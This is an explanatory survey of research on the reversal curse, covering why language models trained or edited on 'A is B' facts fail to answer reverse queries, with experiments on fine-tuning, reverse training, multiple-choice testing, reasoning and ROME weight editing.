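# Whether a fact implanted in a language model as "A is B" can be used from B back to A

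## What it means to implant a relation and query it in reverse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. It learns most of its facts from its pretraining data, the very large body of text on which its developers first train it. Researchers can later implant a fact that the model did not hold before, for example to correct an outdated answer or to study how a network stores facts. They usually check the result by asking for the fact in the same order in which they implanted it, which does not show whether the model can also use the fact in the opposite order.

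Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on short sentences about invented people. In one, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", a work that is also invented. Anyone who has read that sentence can answer both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Models trained on the fact only with the name first could often answer the first question but almost never the second. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse.

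### Triples, inverses and the two queries

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Every relation r has an inverse, r⁻¹, which links the same two things in the opposite order. The inverse of "capital of" is "has as its capital", so (France, has as its capital, Paris) states the same fact as (Paris, capital of, France).

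A forward query names the subject of the implanted statement and asks for the object. A reverse query names the object and asks for the subject. The direction depends on the order of the implanted statement, regardless of which one is a person. If the training sentence is "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the title is the subject, so "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" is the reverse query.

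Many experiments replace a fact that the model already holds. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes such an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the new object. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Paris, capital of, France → England). After this edit, the answer to the forward query, "Paris is the capital of", should change from France to England, and the answer to the reverse query, "What is the capital of England?", should change from London to Paris.

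### Four ways of implanting a fact

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new text that states the fact. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The new text may be only a few dozen paraphrases of the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) instead used 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook chapters, that all treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

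Weight editing makes a small, calculated change to a chosen part of a model's weights to alter one fact. Wang and colleagues require that an edit also change the answers to rewordings of the edited question, while leaving answers to unrelated questions as they were. Plain fine-tuning does not easily meet these two requirements.

Steering changes the vectors a network computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. The simplest way is to add a fixed vector at some layer, and the effect lasts only while that vector is being added.

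In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, usually with some worked examples. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit has no effect once the prompt is removed.

A model may "hold" a fact in this sense only weakly. For three of the methods (all but steering), Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model applied an implanted fact in related tasks and stood by it when challenged. Models acted on facts stated in a prompt but often abandoned them when argued with, and they seldom applied facts implanted by weight editing to related tasks. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents did much better on both counts, at least for facts that were not plainly absurd. Compared with those tests, a reverse query requires very little, since the model only has to recall the same fact starting from B, without further reasoning about the world.

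### When the reverse answer follows from the fact

Berglund and colleagues read "A is B" as a statement of identity. Identity is symmetric, so if Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Most relations are not symmetric. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". It does imply that Alice is among the people who like Bob. Reversing a fact correctly therefore requires swapping the two terms and replacing the relation with its inverse.

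A model could skip the second step and still do well on facts where that step makes no difference. To detect this, Kitouni and colleagues used chains of three invented items, A → B → C, in which the right answer to a question about B is C in the forward direction and A in the backward direction. They trained one left-to-right model on the statements and on copies with the items in reverse order, without marking the copies as reversed. The model gave the item from the wrong end of the chain 44% of the time. When they marked the reversed copies, the error rate fell to zero.

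A reverse query may have more than one right answer, even when it uses the correct inverse relation. Xu and colleagues sort relations into four categories on this basis.

In a one-to-one relation, each subject goes with one object and each object with one subject. The standard example is "capital of", which is usually one-to-one, although South Africa has three capitals. "The capital of England is ..." has one right answer. In a one-to-many relation, a subject can have several objects, but each object has only one subject. Apple developed the iPhone and many other products, but "Who developed the iPhone?" has only one answer.

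A reverse query can have several correct answers when the relation is many-to-one, meaning that several subjects share an object. For example, Kafka wrote *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *The Metamorphosis*. Suppose a researcher implants "*The Trial* is written by Kafka" and then prompts the model with "Kafka wrote ...". *The Castle* is a correct continuation, but it is no evidence either way about the implanted fact. Many-to-many relations have the same problem. Belgium's official languages are Dutch, French and German, but French is also an official language of France, Canada and many other countries, so "Which country has French as an official language?" does not single out Belgium.

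For many-to-one and many-to-many relations, Xu and colleagues therefore ask only a yes-or-no question, such as whether *The Trial* is by Kafka. For the other two categories, they also require the model to produce the subject. A correct "yes" is weaker evidence than a correct name because the question already gives both the subject and the object, and the model only has to confirm that they match.

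When an edit contradicts the truth, testing it in reverse can also require the assumption that the model treats the relation as one-to-one. "Paris is the capital of England" implies that England has Paris as a capital. It implies that London is no longer the right answer only if a country has exactly one capital, which the edit does not state. The edit also leaves France without a capital. A test that accepts only "Paris" as the answer to "What is the capital of England?" therefore assumes that the model applies the one-to-one constraint to the new fact.

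### Two conditional probabilities

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Such a model never looks up a fact as such. It assigns probabilities to continuations, and the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is a different quantity from P(A | B). Take an imaginary collection of 100 sentences, each of which names one book and its author:

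| | Kafka | Another author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trial* | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Another book | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Ten sentences mention *The Trial*, and all of them mention Kafka, so P(Kafka | *The Trial*) = 10/10 = 1. Thirty sentences mention Kafka, and ten of them mention *The Trial*, so P(*The Trial* | Kafka) = 10/30, or about 0.33. The probabilities differ because the same ten sentences are divided by different totals.

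With Daphne Barrington the two numbers would agree. Her name and her title never occur apart, so each predicts the other with certainty, and the counts alone give no reason for a model to know one and not the other. The reason lies in what training adjusts. Kitouni and colleagues work through the smallest case, a text of two tokens with A first and B second. Next-token training tries to raise

log p(A, B) = log p(A) + log p(B | A).

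Training on "A is B" makes A more likely as an opening and B more likely after A, but the training objective does not include p(A | B). By the chain rule of probability, p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B), and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the probability of any text can be decomposed from right to left as validly as from left to right. A perfect model of the text would respect that equality. A neural network, however, does not calculate p(A | B) from the other three quantities. It has to run on a prompt that contains B and not A, and training on "A is B" never rewarded the right answer to that prompt.

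In one sense, the model still contains the information needed to answer the reverse question. Someone with a list of every possible name could feed each one to the model, multiply the probability of the name by the probability of the title given that name, and pick the name with the highest product. The model does not do this search when it generates text in the ordinary way.

Berglund and colleagues make the same point about a single training step. An update on "A is B" depends on how well the model predicted B from A, and does not prepare the model to predict A from B later. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, reversal fails in two simple networks, a bilinear model and a one-layer transformer. In its experiments with deeper transformers, too, training on a pair of tokens in only one direction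 hardly changed the weights for the other direction.

None of this proves that reversal is impossible. Pretraining data contain many facts in both orders, so a network could in principle have learned to store new pairs symmetrically as a general rule. Berglund and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

### Inside a transformer

The models in question are nearly all transformers, a design that handles text as a row of positions, one for each token. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified, the hidden state at position i and layer l is

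h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l).

Each layer keeps the previous hidden state and adds two terms to it. The first, a(i, l), comes from attention, which moves information between positions by computing a weighted sum over the hidden states of other tokens, with weights that depend on how relevant each token is to the current position. The second, m(i, l), comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Wang and colleagues say this layer adds information stored in those matrices, and some researchers treat it as a memory of keys and values. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

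In an autoregressive model, a causal mask restricts attention at position i to positions 1 to i by setting the weight of every later position to zero. Developers train the model on all positions of a text at once, so without the mask it could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it.

Because of the mask, the network's hidden states over Daphne Barrington's name are the same whatever follows the name in the training sentence. The hidden states over the title depend on the name, which comes before it. When training corrects the model's prediction of the title, the correction passes back through attention to the states over the name, and the weights change so that those states help produce the title. In the reverse query, the title comes first, so its hidden states are computed without the name, and the training sentence did not train the network to produce the name from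 them.

Berglund and colleagues report, however, that models reverse a fact without trouble when the prompt states it in full before asking the question. A and B then both come before the answer, so the model can attend to either one.

### Why the tests use invented and counterfactual facts

A well-known real fact is a poor test of reversal because people vary the order in which they mention things, often within a single document. A text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may well begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space". A model that answers both ways about her may have learned each direction from a different sentence. Golovneva and colleagues add that many rarer facts occur only once or a few times in the data, so perhaps in only one order. Both claims are plausible, though neither paper counts how often real facts appear in each order. Outsiders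 usually cannot do this count for commercial models because the developers do not publish the training data.

Invented facts avoid this problem. Berglund and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write fictitious names and descriptions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) reuse the data in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* and explain that pairing the names and descriptions at random keeps the facts from contradicting the pretraining data or already appearing in it. Each description also fits exactly one person, so the relation is one-to-one and every reverse query has a single right answer.

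Research on weight editing mostly uses counterfactual edits, which replace a true fact with a false one. Meng and colleagues chose false facts that the unedited model scored low. Earlier benchmarks had often tested "new" facts that the model already scored highly, which made edits look more successful than they were. Xu and colleagues apply a similar check to the reverse direction, keeping an edit such as Paris → England only if the unedited model answers the reverse query with the old subject, London. The unedited model therefore scores zero on every reverse query, and any correct answer afterwards must come from the edit.

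A failed reverse query means slightly different things in the two designs. Nobody directed "A Journey Through Time" before the experiment, so no established answer competes with Daphne Barrington's name. "What is the capital of England?" already has a very strongly established answer, so an edit could strengthen the link from England to Paris and still leave London as the most probable answer. Researchers who want to detect any effect in the reverse direction therefore also compare the probability of the desired answer before and after the edit.

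## Fine-tuning on facts about invented people

The main evidence for the reversal curse is Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on 90 invented people, including Daphne Barrington. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of three training subsets. The first always put the name before the description, the second always put the description before the name, and the third gave each fact in both orders, though never in the same document. They did not test the models on the people in the third subset, but included them so that a model could learn the general pattern that facts appear in both orders and perhaps apply it to the other 60.

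Each document was a short statement about one person. In earlier work, paraphrases had helped models generalize from a fact, so the training data included 30 versions of each fact, or 60 if the fact appeared in both orders. This made 3,600 documents. The paraphrases changed the wording but kept the order of name and description.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), and repeated the test on a version of Meta's Llama-1 with 7 billion. They then prompted the models with questions and unfinished sentences whose wording had not appeared in training. An answer counted only if it matched the right name or description exactly. The largest GPT-3 scored as follows:

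| Order in training | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. No similar scoring effect explains the reverse scores, which are below the 3.3% expected from guessing at random among the 30 names in the right subset.

Berglund and colleagues tried varying the learning rate and batch size, but neither helped. They also enlarged the data to 100 facts per subset with 100 paraphrases each, or 40,000 documents, and the smallest GPT-3 still scored zero on the reversed facts. Prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, didn't help either. After prompt tuning on Daphne Barrington's fact, Llama-1 predicted the end of the reversed sentence no better from the right opening than from unrelated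 ones.

Word order matters even when the sentence is an instruction. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". They included 1,000 worked examples of following such instructions, then asked questions that had no worked example. Models trained on the question-first form got more than 80% right, while those trained on the answer-first form got less than 7%, a score Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

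There was a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained.

### Whether the correct name becomes any likelier

A score of zero does not rule out partial learning, because the correct name could have become more likely and still ranked behind another. Berglund and colleagues therefore measured probabilities too. For each of the 30 people in the name-first subset, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the correct name, then did the same for a wrong name chosen at random from the fine-tuning data. If the model had learned anything about which name went with which description, the correct names should have scored higher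 on average. The wrong names needed to come from the same data because fine-tuning may make all the names in it more likely, and a before-and-after comparison would have counted that general rise as learning.

Berglund and colleagues ran the test on three fine-tuned copies of each size of GPT-3. For one copy of the largest model, the average score was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random ones, where a score closer to zero means a more likely name. None of the twelve copies showed a statistically significant difference, either in the averages or in the distribution of scores. In eleven of the twelve, the random names scored slightly higher.

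This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer because the comparison would detect learning too weak to change the answer, but it is not very precise. In several runs the two averages differed by almost a full unit, which on a natural-log scale makes one name more than 2.5 times as likely as the other, and with only 30 people even a difference that large was not significant. A single run could miss a small benefit for the correct name. Still, it would be surprising for a real benefit to come out with the wrong sign in eleven of twelve runs, even allowing for all the runs using the same people.

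### Which pretraining texts influence an answer

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is not much like pretraining, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) investigated pretraining with a different method, influence functions. An influence function estimates how much an output's probability would change if a text were added to the training data. Researchers can use it to find the training texts that contribute most to a given answer, without retraining the model to test each one.

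One of their test cases was the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", in which they counted only the probability of the name. The most influential training texts consistently contained the name after a phrase similar to "first President of the United States". For the larger models, this was true even though the exact wording varied substantially between texts.

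Grosse and colleagues then wrote their own training sequences and measured the sequences' influence. According to Berglund and colleagues' summary, texts with the name first had far less influence, and the little they had seemed to come from making the words "George Washington" more likely in general. Likewise, when the task was to translate English into Mandarin, training texts with the Mandarin first had much less influence than texts with the English first.

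These results cover models of up to 52 billion parameters, but outsiders cannot check them because the models are private. The method also relies on a series of approximations, though there is no obvious reason why errors in these would favour one word order over the other. The results support the idea that models learn the two directions of a famous fact from different texts.

### The same facts in the prompt

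Every size of GPT-3 reversed the fact at least 96.7% of the time when the prompt stated it and gave three worked examples. But that prompt contained little else, whereas the fine-tuned models had to find the right person among 90.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on Berglund and colleagues' data or putting the whole training set in the prompt. For each description, they compared the probability of the correct name with the probabilities of three random wrong names, so guessing would score 25%. Without the facts, the model scored close to that. It was almost always right with the training set in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

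A score near zero on a four-option test is much worse than guessing. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce as completions in training, whatever the description. The correct names all belonged to people whose names had come first in training, so the model almost never chose them. The near-zero score therefore reflects a preference for certain names as well as the failure to learn the right pairing. The same preference may explain why random names had a slight advantage in Berglund and colleagues' probability test, if some of the random names belonged to people whose descriptions had come first. In that case, the preference could also have hidden a small gain for the correct names.

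Putting facts in the prompt works less well when the words are unfamiliar. Lampinen and colleagues tested comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and found that putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also lowered the score considerably. They suspect that a model uses a long prompt less well when it doesn't already know the words in it.

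They then used the model's ability to reverse facts in a prompt to improve fine-tuning. In one method, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. In another, they gave it the whole training set and asked it to write down everything that followed from a particular document. Fine-tuning on the original data and these inferences raised the reverse score to about the level reached with all the facts in the prompt.

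The extra training data could state facts in both orders because the instructions for single sentences included reversals as examples, such as going from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". The model reversed facts while they were in its prompt, and fine-tuning then taught it the reversed statements as additional forward facts. The result therefore does not show that the model learned to reverse facts through fine-tuning.

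In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned a model on two sets of facts and added inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than one fine-tuned without any inferences, as the explanation above would predict.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues add the missing B-to-A order mechanically, without needing a model to write inferences. Their method, reverse training, uses every text twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order. It can keep chosen stretches of text, such as names, intact, so that "Daphne Barrington" doesn't become "Barrington Daphne". The reversed sentence about her would then read roughly "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which trains the model to predict the name from the title. When they fine-tuned models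 on invented facts this way, accuracy on reverse queries rose from 0% to between 70% and 100%.

Reverse training doubles the number of tokens the model trains on, so Golovneva and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in two ways. When both kinds of model were given the same texts, the reverse-trained models, which had twice the training, did better on standard tasks. They did far better on reversal tasks when both kinds were given the same amount of computation. The extra training in reverse therefore did not reduce ordinary ability, at least when the model also saw every text in its normal order.

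This remedy's success suggests that a transformer can easily store the reverse direction when its training data requires it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, which proves that even a one-layer transformer can avoid the reversal curse with the right training data.

### Whether varied documents could replace reversed ones

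Reverse training gives the model the reverse order directly. It is less clear whether a large variety of texts about a fact could make it reversible if none of them stated the reverse. Paraphrases alone did not make facts reversible when Berglund and colleagues used as many as 100 per fact, but those paraphrases were isolated statements that linked each person only to a description.

The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues contain much more. The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model proposes kinds of documents that might exist in that world, brainstorms ideas for each, writes the documents, and then criticizes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a major reason the fine-tuned model applied the fact so widely, and that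 fine-tuning on paraphrases of the original description did not work as well.

However, their tests of how widely a model applies a fact use only forward queries. To test the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Each prompt brings up baking, and the model has to supply or use the temperature. The reverse query, "What do people bake at 450°F?", has many correct answers. Tens of thousands of documents about baking would also probably include some that mention the temperature before the cake. A proper test of reversal would need one-to-one facts and training documents with no passages that put B before A.

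The closest evidence comes from another dataset by Lampinen and colleagues, which describes a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The hierarchy is based on real categories, with nonsense words replacing the real terms. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, more often than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the articles provided a second route to the answer. For example, using real words instead of the nonsense ones, a model might train on "birds include eagles" and then have to judge "eagles are a type of bird". If the articles also state that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds through their wings, without reversing the original sentence.

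If this is right, varied documents should help when they mention B alongside other things that lead to A. Real facts often have such connections, but the invented fact about Daphne Barrington did not, because her film appeared only in statements about her. *RECALL* (2025) makes the related argument that naturally occurring patterns in pretraining text can ease the reversal curse without added reversed sentences.

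### Multiple-choice questions

The model may have stored the fact in a usable form but be unable to retrieve it from B, in which case it would be wrong to call all this a failure of learning. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first subsets, leaving out the subset with both orders. They then asked the same questions about every person in two formats, open-ended and multiple-choice with four options.

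The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models. For open questions, the score is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response. For multiple choice, it is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
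| Name first | the description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | the description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

For people whose names came before their descriptions in training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they could usually pick it from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models do not understand that A and B are equivalent. They think the problem is more likely poor recall in the backward direction.

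However, a multiple-choice question, like a yes-or-no question, already contains the correct name. A model can recall the description that goes with each name and choose the name whose description matches the question. That requires only the name-to-description direction, which the model learned in training.

The results for the description-first people fit this explanation well. The models nearly always named Uriah Hawthorne when asked openly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but did only about as well as guessing when they had to choose his name from a list of four. If the models had stored a link that worked in both directions, adding the right answer to the prompt should not have made the question harder. They also can't have been choosing whichever name appeared with the description in training, because that would have worked equally well for both groups.

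Lin and colleagues found further signs that the models start from names, a tendency they call a thinking bias. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the facts began with a name in at least 70% of cases, even when the question gave a description. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another person on the list, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him. They also analyzed attention in two of the models and found that, in the middle and later layers, the names in the prompt affected the answer much more than the descriptions did.

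Additional training did not fix the problem. Models trained for 20 passes through the description-first data, instead of three, still scored at chance. Training on worked multiple-choice questions helped with the people in those questions but not with anyone else.

The multiple-choice results show that the models had learned which names and descriptions belonged together and could use that knowledge when a question supplied both, but they don't show that the models could produce the name from the description alone. Lampinen and colleagues also compared the correct name with three others, but they kept the names out of the prompt and compared only their probabilities. Their fine-tuned model did worse than guessing. The two groups used different models and slightly different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in results is what one would expect if a model needs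 the name in the prompt to use the fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, that models learn the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the object appeared and asked it to supply the object. They then asked about the fact in both directions. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 reliably answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74.0% of the reverse ones. In multiple choice, no model did worse on the reverse questions, and nine did better.

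Their multiple-choice questions have the same weakness as Lin and colleagues': a reverse question includes the subject among its options, so the model can reason forward from it. Their test of whether a model has stored a fact also covers only the forward direction. Because the facts are real, GPT-5 may have seen some of them in both orders, which would help explain its gap of only nine points. The experiment shows that recall is a serious problem for large models, but it can't establish that learning "A is B" created a link from B to A.

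### Proposing names and checking them

If a model can use a fact once it has the name, it might be able to answer a reverse query by supplying names itself. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they could suggest a name, recall what that person is known for, and try another name if this doesn't match the question. This is a practical version of searching a list of every possible name, except that the model has to come up with the list.

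Reasoning does help with real facts. When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, its score rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on forward ones, narrowing the gap from nine points to two. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 was proposing names and checking them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning also helps models answer simple factual questions that require no logical steps, so it may make recall easier in other ways.

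To test the idea on invented people, Chaudhry and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' facts, written with the name before the description. During this stage they also trained it to produce names from the dataset at random, without descriptions. Otherwise the model might never have proposed the right name, because it would never have had to generate any of them.

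Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to search its memory. They gave another Gemini model the correct answers and had it write examples of reasoning that included proposing possible answers and checking them. They discarded the examples that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the first model on the rest. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many questions and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers.

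The resulting model answered reverse queries well above chance but well below a model with all the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that it succeeded by generating candidate names and verifying them, and that reasoning did not let it go directly from a description to a name.

They obtained a similar result with the hierarchy of categories, where they separated strict reversals from those that other facts could support. Reasoning worked much better on the supported reversals. On strict reversals, it still did much worse than having the facts in the prompt. Unlike adding inferences to the training data, however, reasoning continued to help with a second set of facts on which the model had not been trained to reason.

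Checking is the weak point, since Chaudhry and colleagues found that the models were often unreliable when verifying a fact from memory. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model is more likely to give a wrong final answer when it has made up facts in its reasoning. Lin and colleagues' model made this kind of mistake when it credited Xavier Pendleton with Uriah Hawthorne's symphony.

Even a low rate of such mistakes matters when there are many names to check. Suppose a model goes through 30 names in random order, always recognizes the right one, and wrongly accepts each of the others 3% of the time. It would stop at a wrong name in about a third of its searches. The list of possible names would be far longer for real people, and the model would have to use clues in the description to narrow it down before checking.

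## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome with a rank-one edit

Fine-tuning usually changes a very large number of weights, so it is hard to work out why it helps with forward queries but not reverse ones. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), developed by Meng and colleagues, uses a formula to change a single weight matrix. This makes it possible to calculate how an edit affects any vector that enters the matrix, including those a reverse query produces. A well-known demonstration edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

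### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

ROME builds on a view of the feed-forward layer from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each row p of the layer's first matrix goes with one column u of its second, so for an input x and a non-linear function f, the output is a sum (leaving out constant terms):

m = f(x · p₁) u₁ + f(x · p₂) u₂ + … + f(x · pₙ) uₙ.

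The product x · p₁ is large when x points in nearly the same direction as p₁, and the layer then adds a large amount of u₁ to the hidden state. In this sense p₁ is a key and u₁ is the value stored under it. Geva and colleagues conjecture that each key matches a pattern in the preceding text and its value represents the words likely to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in the same way, and reports that the number of entries, n, is typically four times the length of the hidden state.

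An entry of this kind works in one direction. An input that matches p₁ produces u₁, but nothing in the formula turns an input that resembles u₁ into p₁.

Meng and colleagues apply the idea to the second matrix alone and call it a linear associative memory. Their key is the whole list of n numbers that enters this matrix, and their value is the vector that comes out. A fact corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate entry.

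Any matrix can be described this way, because every matrix maps input vectors to output vectors. The description alone is therefore no evidence that a network uses a particular matrix to store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from the observation that the description fits any matrix, and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that works without attention.

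### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a technique they call causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the first run, they record all the hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the initial vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again, that state must carry information about the answer.

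In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. When they restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately, the feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Tests like these usually restore several neighbouring layers together, as Hase and colleagues explain, so they can identify a range of layers but not a single one.

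In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that position at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that those states affect the answer mainly through the feed-forward layers above them.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues propose that a model recalls a fact in two stages. When it reaches the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add known properties of the subject to the hidden state. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the first stage happens at "Tower". The causal mask prevents the hidden state there from depending on "is located in", so the layers have to add the location whatever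 words follow.

### Calculating the edit

ROME changes the second matrix of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. The edit uses a key that represents the subject and a value that makes the model produce the new object.

Meng and colleagues compute the key by running the model on texts that end with the subject's name and recording the vector that enters the matrix at the name's last token. This vector varies a little with the preceding words, so they average it over 50 short, random openings.

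They find the value by optimization. Without changing the weights yet, they directly adjust the layer's output vector at the last subject token, step by step, until the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". They also penalize changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing it is.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

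W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it. The column vectors k and v are the key and value just described. Wk is the layer's current output for the Eiffel Tower, so v − Wk is the correction required. The superscript T means "transposed", which turns the column k into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the layer receives in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k equals v.

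Of all the changes that achieve W′k = v, this one disturbs the layer's outputs for the keys in K the least, as measured by squared error. It has rank one, meaning that it is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. The effect on any other key q is therefore simple:

W′q = Wq + s(q) (v − Wk), where s(q) = kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Every input receives the same correction, multiplied by a number s(q) that measures how strongly the input triggers the edit. s(q) is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's own key and 0 for a key with nothing in common with it. C⁻¹ discounts features that many keys share. Without it, almost any text might trigger the edit to some extent.

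The method works very well in the forward direction. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL. The new object became more likely than the old one in 100.0% of cases with the wording used for the edit, and in 96.4% with paraphrases. The edits did little damage to neighbouring facts. For similar subjects whose correct object was still the old one, that object was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that score to 40.4%.

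All of these prompts name a subject and ask for its object. Meng and colleagues do say that ROME's edits are directional. They write that a model stores the Space Needle's location separately from the fact that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, and that changing both takes two edits.

### Asking for the famous tower in Rome

In the LessWrong forum post *But is it really in Rome?*, Jacques Thibodeau (2022) tested the reverse direction before Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse. He mostly used GPT-2 and sometimes GPT-J.

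When a prompt named the Eiffel Tower, the edited model wrote as though the tower were in Rome. Asked how to get there, it gave directions that went past the Colosseum. But when Thibodeau started from the city, with "The famous tower in Rome is called the", the model continued with "Colosseum", as if it had not been edited. He reports that he swapped subject and object in many other examples and got the same result every time, but he doesn't list them or say how many there were. His tests therefore illustrate the failure without measuring how often it occurs.

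The Rome prompt isn't an ideal reverse query, because Rome has many landmarks and a model could accept that the Eiffel Tower is there but still name another one, though the Colosseum is not a tower. Thibodeau also doesn't report whether the edit made "Eiffel Tower" a more likely continuation of this prompt.

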